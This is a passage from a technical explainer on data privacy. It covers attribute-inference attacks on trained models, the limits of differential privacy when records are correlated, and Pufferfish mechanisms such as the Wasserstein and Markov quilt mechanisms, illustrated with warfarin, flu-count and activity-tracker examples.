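An attacker with 5,000 records gains no clear advantage from the model, since the differences in that column are within the variation between runs. With 50 records, white-box access doubles the attacker's score on the hospital data. The attacker is still imputing in a sense, but gets the population's patterns from the model because 50 records are too few to show them.

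The census figures for imputation look odd because the score should not rise from 25% to 55% when the attacker has a tenth as much data. The imputation network trained on 500 records was probably poor. A better method might have closed part of the gap between 25% and 85%, so that comparison likely overstates how much the model leaked.

### A person's own record and everyone else's

A model can reveal Bob's missing attribute because it memorized his record or because it learned a pattern from other people that also fits him. Staying out of the training data would protect him only in the first case.

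Jayaraman and Evans tried to find out which was at work. In the hospital data, they looked for patients whom imputation would label non-Hispanic but whom the white-box attack strongly flagged as Hispanic. They found about 76 per run, of whom about 39 were Hispanic. They deleted those 39 from the training data and retrained the model. The attack still exposed about 23 of them, although the new model was not trained on their records, and it newly exposed about 11 other patients.

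Training with differential privacy at ε = 1 didn't weaken the attack either. With 5,000 known records, the white-box attack without imputation scored 49% on the hospital data with or without this protection, and on the census data its score rose from 85% to 88% with it. Against the protected models, the attack scored about the same on people outside the training set, with 48% on the hospital data and 89% on the census data.

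The definition of differential privacy explains this. Let p be the probability that an attack names Bob's true value when his record is in the training data, and q the probability when it isn't. The attack uses only the trained model and what the attacker already knew, so applying the inequality to the attack's success and to its failure gives

p ≤ e^ε × q and 1 − p ≥ e^(−ε) × (1 − q)

The same holds with p and q swapped. At ε = 0.1, p must lie between 45.2% and 54.8% if q is 50%, and between 88.9% and 91.0% if q is 90%. Differential privacy keeps p close to q but does not limit q, which depends on what the model learned from everyone else. If a pattern in other people's records is enough to infer Bob's attribute correctly 90% of the time, the guarantee implies that the attack will work nearly as well with his record included.

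The warfarin study seems to contradict this. With a differentially private regression at ε = 1, the attack on VKORC1 was only about 5 points better than guessing the most common variant. But the study had data on just 2,644 patients, so the noise was large enough to damage the model. In simulated clinical trials of private models with ε of 5 or less, the risk of death and other serious harm rose to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the usual fixed starting dose. The noise hid the gene by obscuring the link between gene and dose, which the model was built to capture. A data holder cannot tell from ε alone how well the gene is protected. Fredrikson and colleagues also published the data as a differentially private histogram, a noisy table of how often each combination of attributes occurs, and at every ε they tested, the histogram revealed more about VKORC1 than the private regression did.

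Newer evidence comes from synthetic data, which are artificial records published in place of the real ones they resemble. In *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) ran fourteen attacks against thirteen methods of generating such data or disguising real records. They targeted both people whose records had gone into the release and others from the same population. Most of the attacks' success carried over to the second group, so it reflected patterns in the population rather than memorized records. But two releases that revealed the same amount about people outside the data could differ eightfold in how much they had memorized. One method, a diffusion model, concentrated the risk on demographically unusual people. Attacks can therefore be mostly imputation on average but not for the people most at risk.

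### Measuring the risk against a baseline

Measured leakage depends on the baseline that researchers subtract. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* uses the accuracy of always guessing the most common variant. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), which attacks synthetic data, uses a predictor trained on separate records. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) compares the target model with a second model that has the same design and settings but different training data.

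Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, argue for comparing attacks against the strongest possible baseline. If 98% of construction workers are men, an attack that guesses "male" for all of them reveals nothing, even though its accuracy is far above a 50% baseline. To set the baseline, they delete the target from the original data and apply whatever prediction method works best on the remaining records. Earlier tests also deleted the target, but then anonymized the remaining records and reran the attack on them. Anonymizing usually makes data less accurate, which lowers the baseline and makes the leak look bigger than it is.

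Francis and Wagner apply this reasoning to the warfarin study. The 853 patients outside the training set would have made a better baseline than the most common variant, and using them shrinks the gain from 22 points to 3. They conclude that Fredrikson and colleagues misjudged the risk of releasing the model. They are right about what a patient's own record contributed, but the other 19 points would still matter to an attacker who had no other way to learn how dose relates to genes. By early 2013, more than 50 papers had set out to predict warfarin doses, often from the same two genes, so an attacker had many other ways to learn this.

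Their second change is to let an attack abstain, so that an average over everyone can't hide the few people it identifies with near certainty. Francis and Wagner cite an attack that the US Census Bureau ran on its own published tables from 2010. The attack seemed to reveal people's race and ethnicity, until Francis showed in 2022 that guessing the majority group in each census block did better. The Bureau then revised its analysis to exclude everyone in their block's majority group, and could still predict the race and ethnicity of 0.3% of the population with 95% precision.

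Francis and Wagner combine precision P, the share of guesses that are right, with recall R, the share of people for whom the attack makes a guess:

PRC = (1 − (log R / log R_min)^α) × P

They suggest α = 3 and R_min = 0.0001, the recall at which the score stops depending on precision. They calculate this coefficient for the attack and for the baseline, then combine the two with the advantage formula of Salem and colleagues, using the baseline's coefficient in place of G. They call the result the anonymity loss coefficient (ALC).

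Suppose an attack guesses about 1 person in 100 and is right 90% of the time, while the baseline guesses about everyone and is right 50% of the time. The attack's PRC is (1 − 0.5³) × 0.9 = 0.79, so the ALC is 0.29/0.5, or about 0.58. Francis and Wagner consider data with an ALC under 0.5 safe to release and would examine this case more closely. When they tested moderately anonymized data, their measure flagged over 25% of attacks as risky that the older approach had passed as safe. A stricter baseline lowers the measured risk, so the increase presumably comes from letting attacks abstain.

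Golob and colleagues give more weight to correct guesses of rarer values. If 1 person in 100 has a disease, a correct guess that someone has it counts 99 times as much as a correct guess that someone doesn't. Answering "healthy" every time then scores 50% instead of 99%.

The strict baseline can mislead when people's records are related. If Bob's twin stays in the data after Bob is deleted, the baseline may predict Bob's attribute so well that the release looks harmless. The baseline also assumes an outsider who already has everybody's data except Bob's. Francis and Wagner say this is an ideal, not a model of a real attacker. But under this assumption, the attacker with 50 hospital records, whose score doubled with access to the model, would count as having gained nothing.

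### Protecting the person who sends the query

A model's answers can reveal information about the people who use it, even if the model memorized nothing. Suppose a health app recommends insulin to Bob, and a colleague sees the message on his shared screen. If the colleague knows Bob's age, height and other attributes, they can try different values for his body mass index and see which ones produce that recommendation. Bob's record was never in the training data, so differential privacy during training does not limit what the message reveals about him.

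*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guarantee for this situation. An input x has (R, α)-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least 1 − α, the model gives the same answer for every input within distance R of x. An observer who sees the answer and must guess whether it came from x or from some other input in that range is then right at most ½ + α/2 of the time, which is 50.5% when α = 0.01.

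The service makes thousands of copies of the query, adds random noise to each and returns the most common answer, so small changes to the input rarely change the result. Jin and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 medical insurance records with a classifier that flags high-risk people. The attacker knew everything about a flagged person except their age, and searched for the youngest age at which the classifier would still flag them. Without protection, the attacker could typically place the person between about 36 and 60 years old. With the most noise and 5,000 copies per query, the range widened to 30–60, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 84%. A middle setting kept accuracy at 93% and added about four years to the range.

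That is a modest gain for the accuracy lost, at least in this test. The guarantee is also weakest for people near the edge of a category. If a classifier labels some ages "high risk" and others "not high risk", two people just either side of a cutoff get different answers. In Pufferfish terms, the method protects pairs of nearby values around a particular person, and how near they must be varies from person to person. Jin and colleagues present the method as an addition to differentially private training, which protects the people in the training data.

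### Whether an accurate guess is a harm

Many leading researchers in differential privacy hold that inferring something about a person from population patterns does not violate anyone's privacy. In 2021 a group led by Kenny predicted the race of 5.8 million North Carolina voters from their names, addresses and census data. The predictions were as accurate with data processed by the Census Bureau's new differentially private system as with the earlier data, and the group concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that the system was working as intended. They liken the predictions to concluding that a smoker has a raised risk of cancer, much as in the earlier example of Alice. They write that calling such a conclusion a violation is "to define science to be a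 privacy attack".

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) argues, for the same reason, against measuring privacy by how much a release changes an outsider's beliefs. That measure would count every useful finding about the population as a breach.

Bun and colleagues add that the voter predictions are not really about the individual, since a voter who moved across the country might get a different prediction. That is true of the method, but an attacker who knows a voter's current address can still use it to make a prediction about that voter.

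Jayaraman and Evans agree that a release adds no risk when outsiders could make the same guess from public data. But a hospital's model may contain patterns that nobody outside the hospital knows. They cite the computer scientist Graham Cormode's argument that a model which enables more accurate guesses about a person is a privacy risk, whether or not that person was in the training data. Someone who loses a job over a correct guess about their health is harmed just as much if the guess came from other people's records.

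Both positions seem right about their own examples. The link between smoking and cancer is public, and suppressing it would lead to deaths. A private model's patterns may be useful to few people besides the attacker.

Where the pattern does harm, the remaining options are to restrict who can use the model or to change what it reveals. Deleting the sensitive column before training is not enough. *DIKAIOS* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022) attacked models trained without the sensitive attribute by training a second model to infer it from the first one's predictions. This works whenever predictions tend to differ between groups, such as men and women. Some methods for making models fair try to remove such differences, and if they succeeded completely, the predictions alone would reveal nothing about sex. Aalmoes and colleagues tested two of these methods and found that the remaining risk varied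 unpredictably with each group's share of the data. Removing the differences cannot work for warfarin, because a dose unrelated to the patient's genes would defeat the purpose of the model.

### The population pattern and the prior

The discriminative pair is "Bob has the marker" and "Bob does not have the marker". The mechanism is the training procedure, and its output is the model. Suppose 80% of patients on a low dose have the marker. A hospital trains a model on so many patients that it shows this share accurately, even with differential privacy at ε = 0.1. Two outsiders, Ann and Ben, know that Bob takes a low dose.

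Ann already knows the 80% figure, so before the release her odds that Bob has the marker are 4 to 1. Nothing she learns about other patients changes that, and Bob's own record can shift her odds by a factor of at most e^0.1. Her probability that Bob has the marker therefore ends up between 78.4% and 81.6%.

Ben doesn't know the figure and thinks 80% and 20% are equally likely, so he starts by giving Bob a 50% chance of having the marker. He learns from the model that the figure is 80%, and raises Bob's chance to 80%. His odds have gone from 1 to 4, which breaks the Pufferfish inequality for any ε below ln 4, or about 1.39. The same would have happened if Bob's record had never been in the data.

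Differential privacy doesn't cover Ben because he doesn't treat patients' records as independent. To him, each low-dose patient with the marker is evidence for the 80% figure, and so also evidence about Bob. The adversaries whom Kifer and Machanavajjhala match to differential privacy are each already certain, rightly or wrongly, how common the marker is among low-dose patients, so data about other people can't change their beliefs about Bob.

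So the disagreement over imputation is about whether Θ should include people like Ben. Leaving him out assumes outsiders already know the pattern, which fits smoking and cancer, and probably warfarin too. If Θ includes him, the hospital can't publish anything that would teach him the pattern, however many patients it has. The attackers with 5,000 hospital records were close to Ann's position and gained about 2 points from white-box access, while those with 50 records were closer to Ben's and gained 26.

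In an intermediate case, every outsider already knows that the share is between 70% and 80%, which correspond to odds of 2.33 and 4. Learning the exact share can then change their odds by a factor of at most 4/2.33, or 1.71, however they weigh the possibilities within that range. The hospital's training at ε = 0.1 would satisfy Pufferfish privacy for all of them with ε = 0.64, of which 0.54 covers what they learn about patients in general and 0.1 covers Bob's own record.

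## Releasing a flu count for people who infect one another

Flu spreads from person to person, unlike the genetic marker in the warfarin study. If Alice has flu, the people around her are more likely to have it, so their records carry information about her. A published count of flu cases can therefore expose her through her own case, which adds one to the count, and through related cases, which may add more. The usual Laplace noise is only large enough to hide her own case.

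*Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (Song, Wang and Chaudhuri, 2016) uses a flu count for four people to show how much more noise the second effect requires. The discriminative pair is "Alice has flu" and "Alice does not have flu".

### Four people and one count

The outsider's prior gives the chance that 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the four people are ill, and treats the four alike. If j people are ill, Alice is one of them with probability j/4. The prior chance that three people are ill is 0.15, so the chance that three are ill and Alice is among them is 0.15 × 3/4 = 0.1125. Adding these terms over all j gives a 50% chance that Alice is ill. Dividing each term by 0.5 gives the distribution of the count if she is ill, and the same steps with (4 − j)/4 give the distribution if she is well.

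| Number of people ill | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's prior | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| If Alice is ill | 0 | 0.075 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.2 |
| If Alice is well | 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0 |

The correlation here is weak. Each of the other three has a 51.7% chance of being ill if Alice is ill and a 48.3% chance if she is well. The difference is larger at the extremes. The chance that all three others are ill is 20% if Alice is ill and 7.5% if she is well. If each person were ill independently with probability 1/2, it would be 12.5% either way.

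Suppose the data holder adds Lap(1) noise, which gives differential privacy with ε = 1. If infections were independent fair coin flips, Alice's illness would raise the count by exactly one without changing anyone else's chance of infection. A published value of 4 or more would be e ≈ 2.72 times as likely if she is ill, so an outsider who had put her chance of being ill at 50% would raise it to 73.1%, the limit for ε = 1.

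Under the correlated prior, the same published value is stronger evidence. For any output of 4 or more, the noise makes a true count of j more likely in proportion to e^j. Weighting each column of the table this way gives

if Alice is ill: 0.075e + 0.5e² + 0.225e³ + 0.2e⁴ ≈ 19.34

if Alice is well: 0.2 + 0.225e + 0.5e² + 0.075e³ ≈ 6.01

The ratio is 3.22, which exceeds the bound and raises the outsider's belief from 50% to 76.3%. For this prior, the release satisfies Pufferfish privacy only if ε is at least about 1.17.

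The overshoot is small because the correlation is weak. If the four people always caught flu together or not at all, the count would be 4 or 0. The ratio would be e⁴, or about 55, and the outsider's belief would rise from 50% to 98.2%.

An outsider who already knew whether each of the other three was ill would learn less from the release. This person would learn nothing new about those three, so the odds on Alice could change by a factor of at most 2.72. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) point out in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* that "strong adversary", the usual name for someone who knows every record but one, is misleading because a less informed outsider can learn more from the same release.

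### What independence has to do with it

Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove three theorems about how a privacy guarantee depends on the correlations that outsiders may believe in.

The first case covers outsiders who assume that people's records are independent. For every person, such as Alice, and every value t, a discriminative pair contrasts "Alice's record is in the data and has value t" with "Alice's record is not in the data". The prior set contains every distribution in which each person has their own probability of being in the data and their own distribution of values, independent of everyone else's. With these choices, a mechanism satisfies ε-Pufferfish privacy exactly when it satisfies the add-or-remove version of ε-differential privacy. A similar result holds for the version of differential privacy in which a record changes value.

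Differential privacy is enough here, as it was for the cancer count, because an outsider who believes the records are independent has the same expectations about the other records whether or not Alice is in the data. Any difference in the probability of an output therefore comes from her own record, and differential privacy limits that difference to a factor of e^ε.

The converse holds because the prior set includes outsiders who, like the exact-but-one attacker, are certain about everyone but Alice. For every pair of neighbouring databases, some such outsider is unsure only which of the two is the real one.

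The second theorem shows that differential privacy is no longer equivalent to Pufferfish privacy at the same ε once the prior set includes even one distribution with correlated records. Some differentially private mechanisms then let an outsider's odds change by more than a factor of e^ε. The flu count with Lap(1) noise is an example.

Correlation between records can also make a mechanism leak less. If exactly two of the four people always caught flu, the count would be 2 whether or not Alice was ill, so the data holder could publish it without noise and reveal nothing about her.

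The third theorem, described earlier, is that a mechanism must make every two databases nearly indistinguishable if the prior set contains every possible distribution. Any two different databases differ in at least one person's presence or value. An outsider who believes the true database is one of the two could identify it by learning that person's record, so hiding the record means hiding which database is real. For a flu count in a city of a million, the output would have to look almost the same whether nobody or everybody was ill. Laplace noise would need a scale of 1,000,000/ε to achieve this.

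A useful flu count therefore has to rest on a prior set that allows some correlations and excludes others.

### The Wasserstein mechanism

Song and colleagues gave the first mechanism that works for any choice of secrets, pairs and priors, called the Wasserstein mechanism. It measures how far apart two distributions of the answer are, such as the last two rows of the flu table, whereas the Laplace mechanism measures how far the exact answer can move when one record changes.

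To compare the two rows, imagine each as piles of sand standing at the positions 0 to 4. Someone has to rearrange the first row into the second by carrying sand along the line. There are many ways to do this, and each has a longest carry. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is the length of the longest carry in the arrangement that makes it as short as possible. In symbols, for distributions μ and ν,

W∞(μ, ν) = inf over γ of max |x − y|

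where γ is a plan that assigns an amount of probability to each move from x to y, turning μ into ν. The maximum is over the moves that the plan uses.

The mechanism has four steps:

1. For each prior and each discriminative pair, work out the distribution of the exact answer under each of the two secrets. Skip any pair in which the prior rules out one of the secrets.
2. Find the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.
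3. Take the largest distance over all priors and pairs, and call it W.
4. Publish the exact answer plus Lap(W/ε) noise.

The first three steps use only the priors and the query, so the amount of noise reveals nothing about the actual data.

In the flu example, the following plan turns the distribution for "Alice is ill" into the one for "Alice is well":

| Count if Alice is ill | Count if Alice is well | Probability moved | Distance |
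|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.075 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.225 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.225 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.075 | 1 |

This plan moves no probability further than 2, and every plan must move some probability at least that far. The "well" distribution has probability 0.2 at a count of 0, but the "ill" distribution has a total of only 0.075 at counts of 0 and 1, so the other 0.125 must come from a count of 2 or higher. Therefore W = 2, and the mechanism adds Lap(2/ε) noise.

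The same table shows why this is enough noise. One row moves a probability of 0.125 from a count of 4 to a count of 2. With Laplace noise of scale b, any published value is at most e^(2/b) times as likely if the true count is 4 as if it is 2. Setting b = 2/ε makes that factor e^ε. Every other row moves probability a distance of 2 or less, so its factor is no larger. Adding up the rows gives the total probability of the published value under each secret, and the two totals also differ by a factor of at most e^ε.

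If each person's illness were an independent coin flip, changing Alice from ill to well would lower every possible count by exactly one. W would then be 1, and the mechanism would add the usual Lap(1/ε) noise. Song and colleagues note that their mechanism reduces to the Laplace mechanism whenever Pufferfish privacy reduces to differential privacy.

### How much accuracy it costs

Another way to handle related records is group differential privacy, which applies the differential privacy inequality to changes in a whole group's records at once. All four people are related here, and changing all their records can change the count by 4, so this method adds Lap(4/ε) noise. At ε = 1, the three amounts of noise compare as follows for the correlated prior:

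| Method | Noise | Standard deviation | Highest belief from a 50% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Lap(1) | 1.4 | 76.3% |
| Wasserstein mechanism | Lap(2) | 2.8 | 63.7% |
| Group differential privacy | Lap(4) | 5.7 | 56.9% |

The limit for ε = 1 is 73.1%, so the Wasserstein mechanism protects Alice more than the guarantee requires. It scales the noise to the farthest distance any probability has to move, even though only a quarter of the probability moves that far. In this example, Lap(1.16) would be enough to keep every outsider with this prior within the bound.

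For a group of four, Lap(2) noise makes the count nearly useless. But if the data holder publishes one total for a thousand such groups, with no infection between groups, W is still at most 2, because the other groups' cases have the same distribution whether or not Alice is ill. The noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8, which hardly matters for a total of around 2,000 cases.

Larger groups need more noise. Suppose an outsider thinks that every total from 0 to 100 is equally likely in a school of 100 pupils, and that each pupil is equally likely to be among the ill. If Alice is ill, each of the others has a 2/3 chance of being ill, and if she is well the chance is 1/3. W is then 43, compared with 100 for group differential privacy. Noise of that size would make the count for one school useless, but it could be small relative to a national total.

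Song and colleagues prove that when the aim is to hide each person's value, W never exceeds the sensitivity that group differential privacy would use. The two are equal when all four people fall ill together or not at all, because all the probability then has to move from 4 to 0. The Wasserstein mechanism adds less noise than group differential privacy only when Alice's illness leaves some doubt about everyone else's.

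Other researchers have tried to measure correlation more simply. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) survey several methods in *Correlated Data in Differential Privacy*. One multiplies the sensitivity by the largest number of correlated records, which again gives Lap(4/ε) for the flu count. In *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal give each pair of records a coefficient from 0 to 1 that reflects how much one record depends on the other. Their method multiplies each related record's sensitivity by its coefficient and sums the results, so a weakly related record adds little noise. They acknowledge that the method considers records only in pairs and that the data holder has to know the coefficients. The privacy guarantee can fail if the coefficients are underestimated, though overestimating them is safe.

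To use the Wasserstein mechanism, the data holder also has to know how illness spreads. The flu example uses a single prior, while a real data holder would list several and use the largest distance that any of them produces. The guarantee is weaker or absent against an outsider whose beliefs are not on the list.

### Computing the distance

Song and colleagues warn that their mechanism may take too long to compute. There are 2^n combinations of ill and well among n people, which is over a billion for 30 people. Unless some structure simplifies the calculation, the data holder must add up the probabilities of all those combinations to find the distribution of the count, and repeat this for every pair and every prior. The four-person example avoids most of this work because its prior treats everyone alike.

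The second step, finding the distance, has a shortcut. In *Kantorovich Mechanism for Pufferfish Privacy*, Ding (2022) explains that the ∞-Wasserstein distance is hard to compute directly because the optimization problem is not convex, so standard methods for finding the best plan do not apply. Ding instead uses the plan with the smallest average move, called the Kantorovich optimal transport plan, and proves that its longest move gives the same amount of noise as the ∞-Wasserstein distance.

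The data holder can derive this plan from the two cumulative distributions by matching equal shares of probability, starting at the lowest count. In the flu example, the lowest 20% of the "well" distribution is at a count of 0. The lowest 20% of the "ill" distribution is 7.5% at a count of 1 and 12.5% at a count of 2, so those amounts move to 0. Continuing upwards gives the rest of the table above.

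Ding also derives a looser condition that still guarantees Pufferfish privacy but can require less noise. In Ding's experiments, this condition made the released data more accurate. The shortcut does not reduce the work of the first step, because it takes the distributions of the answer as given.

*Multi-user Pufferfish Privacy* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) covers sums of values reported by many users, where a user may change their value, leave or be replaced by someone with a different distribution. In some cases, the data holder can set the noise for one user from that user's own values or distribution, without working out the distribution of the total. This doesn't help with flu, because the method assumes that users' values are independent.

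For related records, Song and colleagues offer an alternative that requires less computation, the Markov quilt mechanism. It works when a known network describes how the records depend on one another.

### What differential privacy promises when records are correlated

Many papers say that differential privacy assumes independent records. Its defenders disagree, arguing that it guarantees only that including Alice's record makes little difference to what an outsider concludes, and that this guarantee holds no matter how the records are correlated.

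Pufferfish privacy compares an outsider's beliefs before and after a release. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) instead compares the outsider's beliefs after a release that uses Alice's real record with their beliefs after one in which the data holder has replaced her record with a fixed default value. The outsider knows which kind of release it is.

In the four-person example, suppose the default is "well" and the published value is 4 or more. With Alice's real record, the outsider goes from 50% to 76.3%. With the default, the same value still says something about Alice through the other three people, and the outsider goes to 54.2%. In terms of odds, the whole release contributes a factor of 3.22, which splits into

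3.22 ≈ 1.18 × 2.72

The first factor comes from the other people's records and the second from her own. In this example, differential privacy limits the second factor to e^ε but does not limit the first.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith prove a bound of this kind for every prior, however correlated the records are. Under ε-differential privacy, replacing one person's record with the default changes the probability that the outsider gives to any particular database by a factor of at most e^(2ε). The bound has two factors of e^ε because the replacement can change both the probability of the output given that database and the overall probability of the output, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule.

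The proof needs no assumption about how flu spreads. The tradeoff is that the bound does not limit how far either release can move the outsider from their starting belief.

Tschantz and colleagues describe the same guarantee in terms of cause and effect. Pufferfish privacy concerns what an outsider would expect to see if Alice's record says "ill". Since her record is linked to other people's, this includes the extra cases that tend to accompany hers. The causal question is what would happen if somebody changed the entry in Alice's record and touched nothing else. In the usual notation for causal reasoning, the comparison is between

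P(output | do(record = "ill")) and P(output | do(record = "well"))

where "do" means setting the value by intervention instead of learning it. Tschantz and colleagues prove that differential privacy is equivalent to keeping these two probabilities within a factor of e^ε for every person, every pair of values and every distribution of the data. In the flu example, changing Alice's entry changes the count by one, and the ratio is at most 2.72 with Lap(1) noise. The 3.22 found earlier measures an association, and differential privacy makes no promise about associations.

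They illustrate the difference with Ada and her son Byron, who are thinking of joining a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect the survey's result through her own answer and through Byron's, because he inherited some of them. If both join, changing Ada's genes could have twice the effect that ε allows for one record. If only Ada's answer changes, Byron's stays the same, so the usual limit applies. The guarantee covers the data point Ada supplies, but her genes are a separate variable that also affects Byron's data point.

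Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, made a similar distinction in comments on the post by Liu and colleagues. They had written that differential privacy is vulnerable when data are correlated, and described using people's friendships to infer sensitive locations from differentially private answers about Gowalla, a location-based social network. McSherry didn't dispute that such inferences are possible, but objected to the claim that the guarantee depends on independence. McSherry wrote that the guarantee still holds when records are correlated. It protects the data that come from a person, though other data may still contain facts about that person.

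Mittal replied that removing one's own genetic data from a database may not keep them secret if a close relative's data remain. McSherry agreed, but questioned whether anyone has the right to suppress a relative's contribution to protect their own secret.

### When taking part is not a choice

The defenders' argument works best when Alice is deciding whether to join a study. Under differential privacy, joining adds little risk for her, and any remaining risk comes from data that other people were free to give.

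Song and colleagues describe a different situation, in which a school or workplace decides for everyone. Alice doesn't choose whether to include her record, so a guarantee about the effect of adding it doesn't help her decide anything. Her classmates haven't chosen to contribute either, which weakens McSherry's point about their rights. The school chooses whether to publish the count, and that decision should depend on how much an outsider would learn about Alice from the whole release, including from the other records.

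The case where four people always fall ill together shows how much the two guarantees can differ. With Lap(1) noise and Alice's real record, a published value of 4 or more raises the outsider's belief that she has flu from 50% to 98.2%. If the data holder replaces her record with "well", the same value raises it to 95.3%. The release satisfies differential privacy, since her record changed the odds by a factor of only 2.72, but the outsider is almost certain that she has flu either way.

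Kifer and Machanavajjhala make a related objection to the comparison that Kasiviswanathan and Smith use. Deleting Alice's record doesn't undo her influence on other people. If she infected three colleagues, their records still show those infections. A Pufferfish guarantee can account for that influence, provided the set of priors describes it.

Bai and colleagues extended this argument in 2026. They describe differential privacy as comparing the real database with an imagined one that poses no risk to Alice. With an infectious disease, removing only her record still leaves her at risk, because the records of people she may have infected are strong clues to whether she was ill. The only safe comparison might be an empty database, since one contagious person could affect every record. But a release that had to look much like one from an empty database would be useless. They conclude that such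 data need a guarantee based on an outsider's beliefs.

This seems right for the school, but such a guarantee also has a drawback. An outsider who thinks every total from 0 to 100 is equally likely could think so because they know that flu spreads quickly through schools, or because they think that pupils fall ill independently, all with the same unknown probability, and that every value of that probability is equally likely. Both explanations give the same probability to every possible database, so they are the same prior in Pufferfish, and protecting against either takes noise of scale 43/ε.

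For the second outsider, the noise hides how common the illness is. Ben learned this from the hospital's model, and a health agency may want the public to know it. The school can't keep the first outsider in the prior set and drop the second. It could assume, as with the hospital's model, that outsiders already know roughly how common the illness is. That would reduce the noise but leave out anyone who didn't know.

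## Releasing activity and electricity records from a single source

A fitness tracker or an electricity meter records thousands of readings about one person or household. Like flu cases, the readings are correlated, because someone who is sitting at 10:30 is probably still sitting a minute later. But they come in a fixed order, and the correlation between two readings fades as the time between them grows. Song and colleagues used this to design the Markov quilt mechanism, their faster alternative to the Wasserstein mechanism.

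In their main example, the data holder publishes a histogram of the share of a week that one person spent on each activity. The secrets are facts such as "Bob was sitting at 10:30 on 4 January", and each forms a discriminative pair with every other activity at that moment. The overall pattern of the week is not a secret, since the histogram is meant to show it. Electricity records raise the same problem because a household's power use at a given time can reveal whether anyone is home, as Song and Chaudhuri (2017) point out in *Composition Properties of Inferential Privacy for Time-Series Data*.

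### Hiding one reading or all of them

Differential privacy usually hides whether a person's data were included, which is pointless for a histogram known to be about Bob. A data holder could instead treat each reading as a separate record and add Lap(1/ε) noise to a count, which would be enough if the readings were independent.

Suppose a tracker takes five readings of whether Bob is sitting. Each reading matches the one before with probability 0.9, and an outsider who knows this starts with a 50% belief that Bob was sitting at the third reading. The data holder publishes the number of sitting readings with Lap(1) noise added. A published value of 5 or more, which happens about one time in five, raises the outsider's belief to 97%, while Pufferfish privacy with ε = 1 allows at most 73%.

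Group differential privacy avoids this by hiding all T readings together, which requires noise of scale T/ε. At ε = 1, this scale equals the largest possible count, and a longer series doesn't help because the noise grows with it.

### A Markov chain as the prior

In a Markov chain, each reading depends on the earlier ones only through the reading just before it. The chain is specified by the probabilities for the first reading and a transition matrix, which gives the probability of each next state given the current one. Song and colleagues treat each prior in Θ as one such chain over activities, and Θ can contain several chains if the data holder isn't sure how people switch between activities.

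In the chain from the five-reading example, if Bob is sitting now, the chance that he is sitting at the next reading is 90%. After five readings it is 66%, and after twenty it is 50.6%, so by then an outsider can infer almost nothing about his current activity from the first reading.

Song and colleagues measure this with max-influence. For a secret reading Xᵢ and a set of other readings X_Q, it is

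I = max ln [ P(X_Q = x | Xᵢ = a, θ) / P(X_Q = x | Xᵢ = b, θ) ]

where the maximum is over all values a and b of the secret reading, all values x of the other readings, and all priors θ. If I is 0, the other readings reveal nothing about the secret one. If I is ln 2, seeing them can change an outsider's odds by a factor of at most 2.

### How the mechanism sets the noise

To protect one reading, the mechanism picks a reading on each side of it as a separator, and these separators form the "quilt". Readings between the separators, including the protected one, count as nearby, and readings beyond them count as remote. The mechanism can also use only one separator, in which case every reading on the side without a separator counts as nearby, or none, in which case the whole series does.

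The noise scale comes from a search over these splits:

1. For each split, count the nearby readings, n, and calculate the max-influence I of the secret reading on the separators.
2. Give the split the score n / (ε − I). If I is ε or more, the split is unusable.
3. Keep the lowest score for that reading.
4. Repeat for every reading and every prior, and take the highest of the scores kept.
5. Multiply by the most that one reading can change the answer, and add Laplace noise of that scale.

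The multiplier is 1 for a single count. For a histogram of counts it is 2, because changing a reading lowers one activity's count by one and raises another's by one.

To see why this noise is enough, suppose an outsider knew every reading except the nearby ones. The nearby readings can change the count by at most n, so with noise of scale n / (ε − I), seeing the noisy count changes the odds of the secret by a factor of at most e^(ε − I). The known readings are also evidence about the secret, but the remote ones add nothing once the separators are known, because in a Markov chain any influence on them has to pass through the separators. The known readings can therefore change the odds by a factor of at most e^I, which limits the total change to a factor of e^ε.

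Moving the separators further out lowers I but raises n, and the search finds the best balance between the two. Bai and colleagues point out that the result is the ordinary Laplace mechanism with ε replaced by the smaller value (ε − I)/n.

### A chain of three readings

Song and colleagues work through a series of three readings at ε = 10. Each reading is one of two states, here called "sitting" and "active". The first reading is sitting with probability 0.8. After a sitting reading, the next is sitting with probability 0.9. After an active reading, the next is active with probability 0.6.

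The secret here is the middle reading. The third reading is active with probability 0.6 if the middle one is active and 0.1 if the middle one is sitting, a ratio of 6. No other value of the third reading gives a larger ratio, so the max-influence on the third reading is ln 6. The max-influence on the first reading is also ln 6, for a total of 2 ln 6.

| Separating readings | Nearby readings | Max-influence | Score |
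|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| First | 2 | ln 6 ≈ 1.79 | 0.2437 |
| Third | 2 | ln 6 ≈ 1.79 | 0.2437 |
| First and third | 1 | ln 36 ≈ 3.58 | 0.1558 |

When the middle reading is the secret, the best split uses both outer readings as separators. The first and third readings need less noise when they are the secret, with a score of about 0.12 each, so the mechanism adds the noise the middle reading needs, Lap(0.1558), to a count. If the readings were independent, Lap(0.1) would be enough to hide one of them. Group differential privacy would add Lap(0.3).

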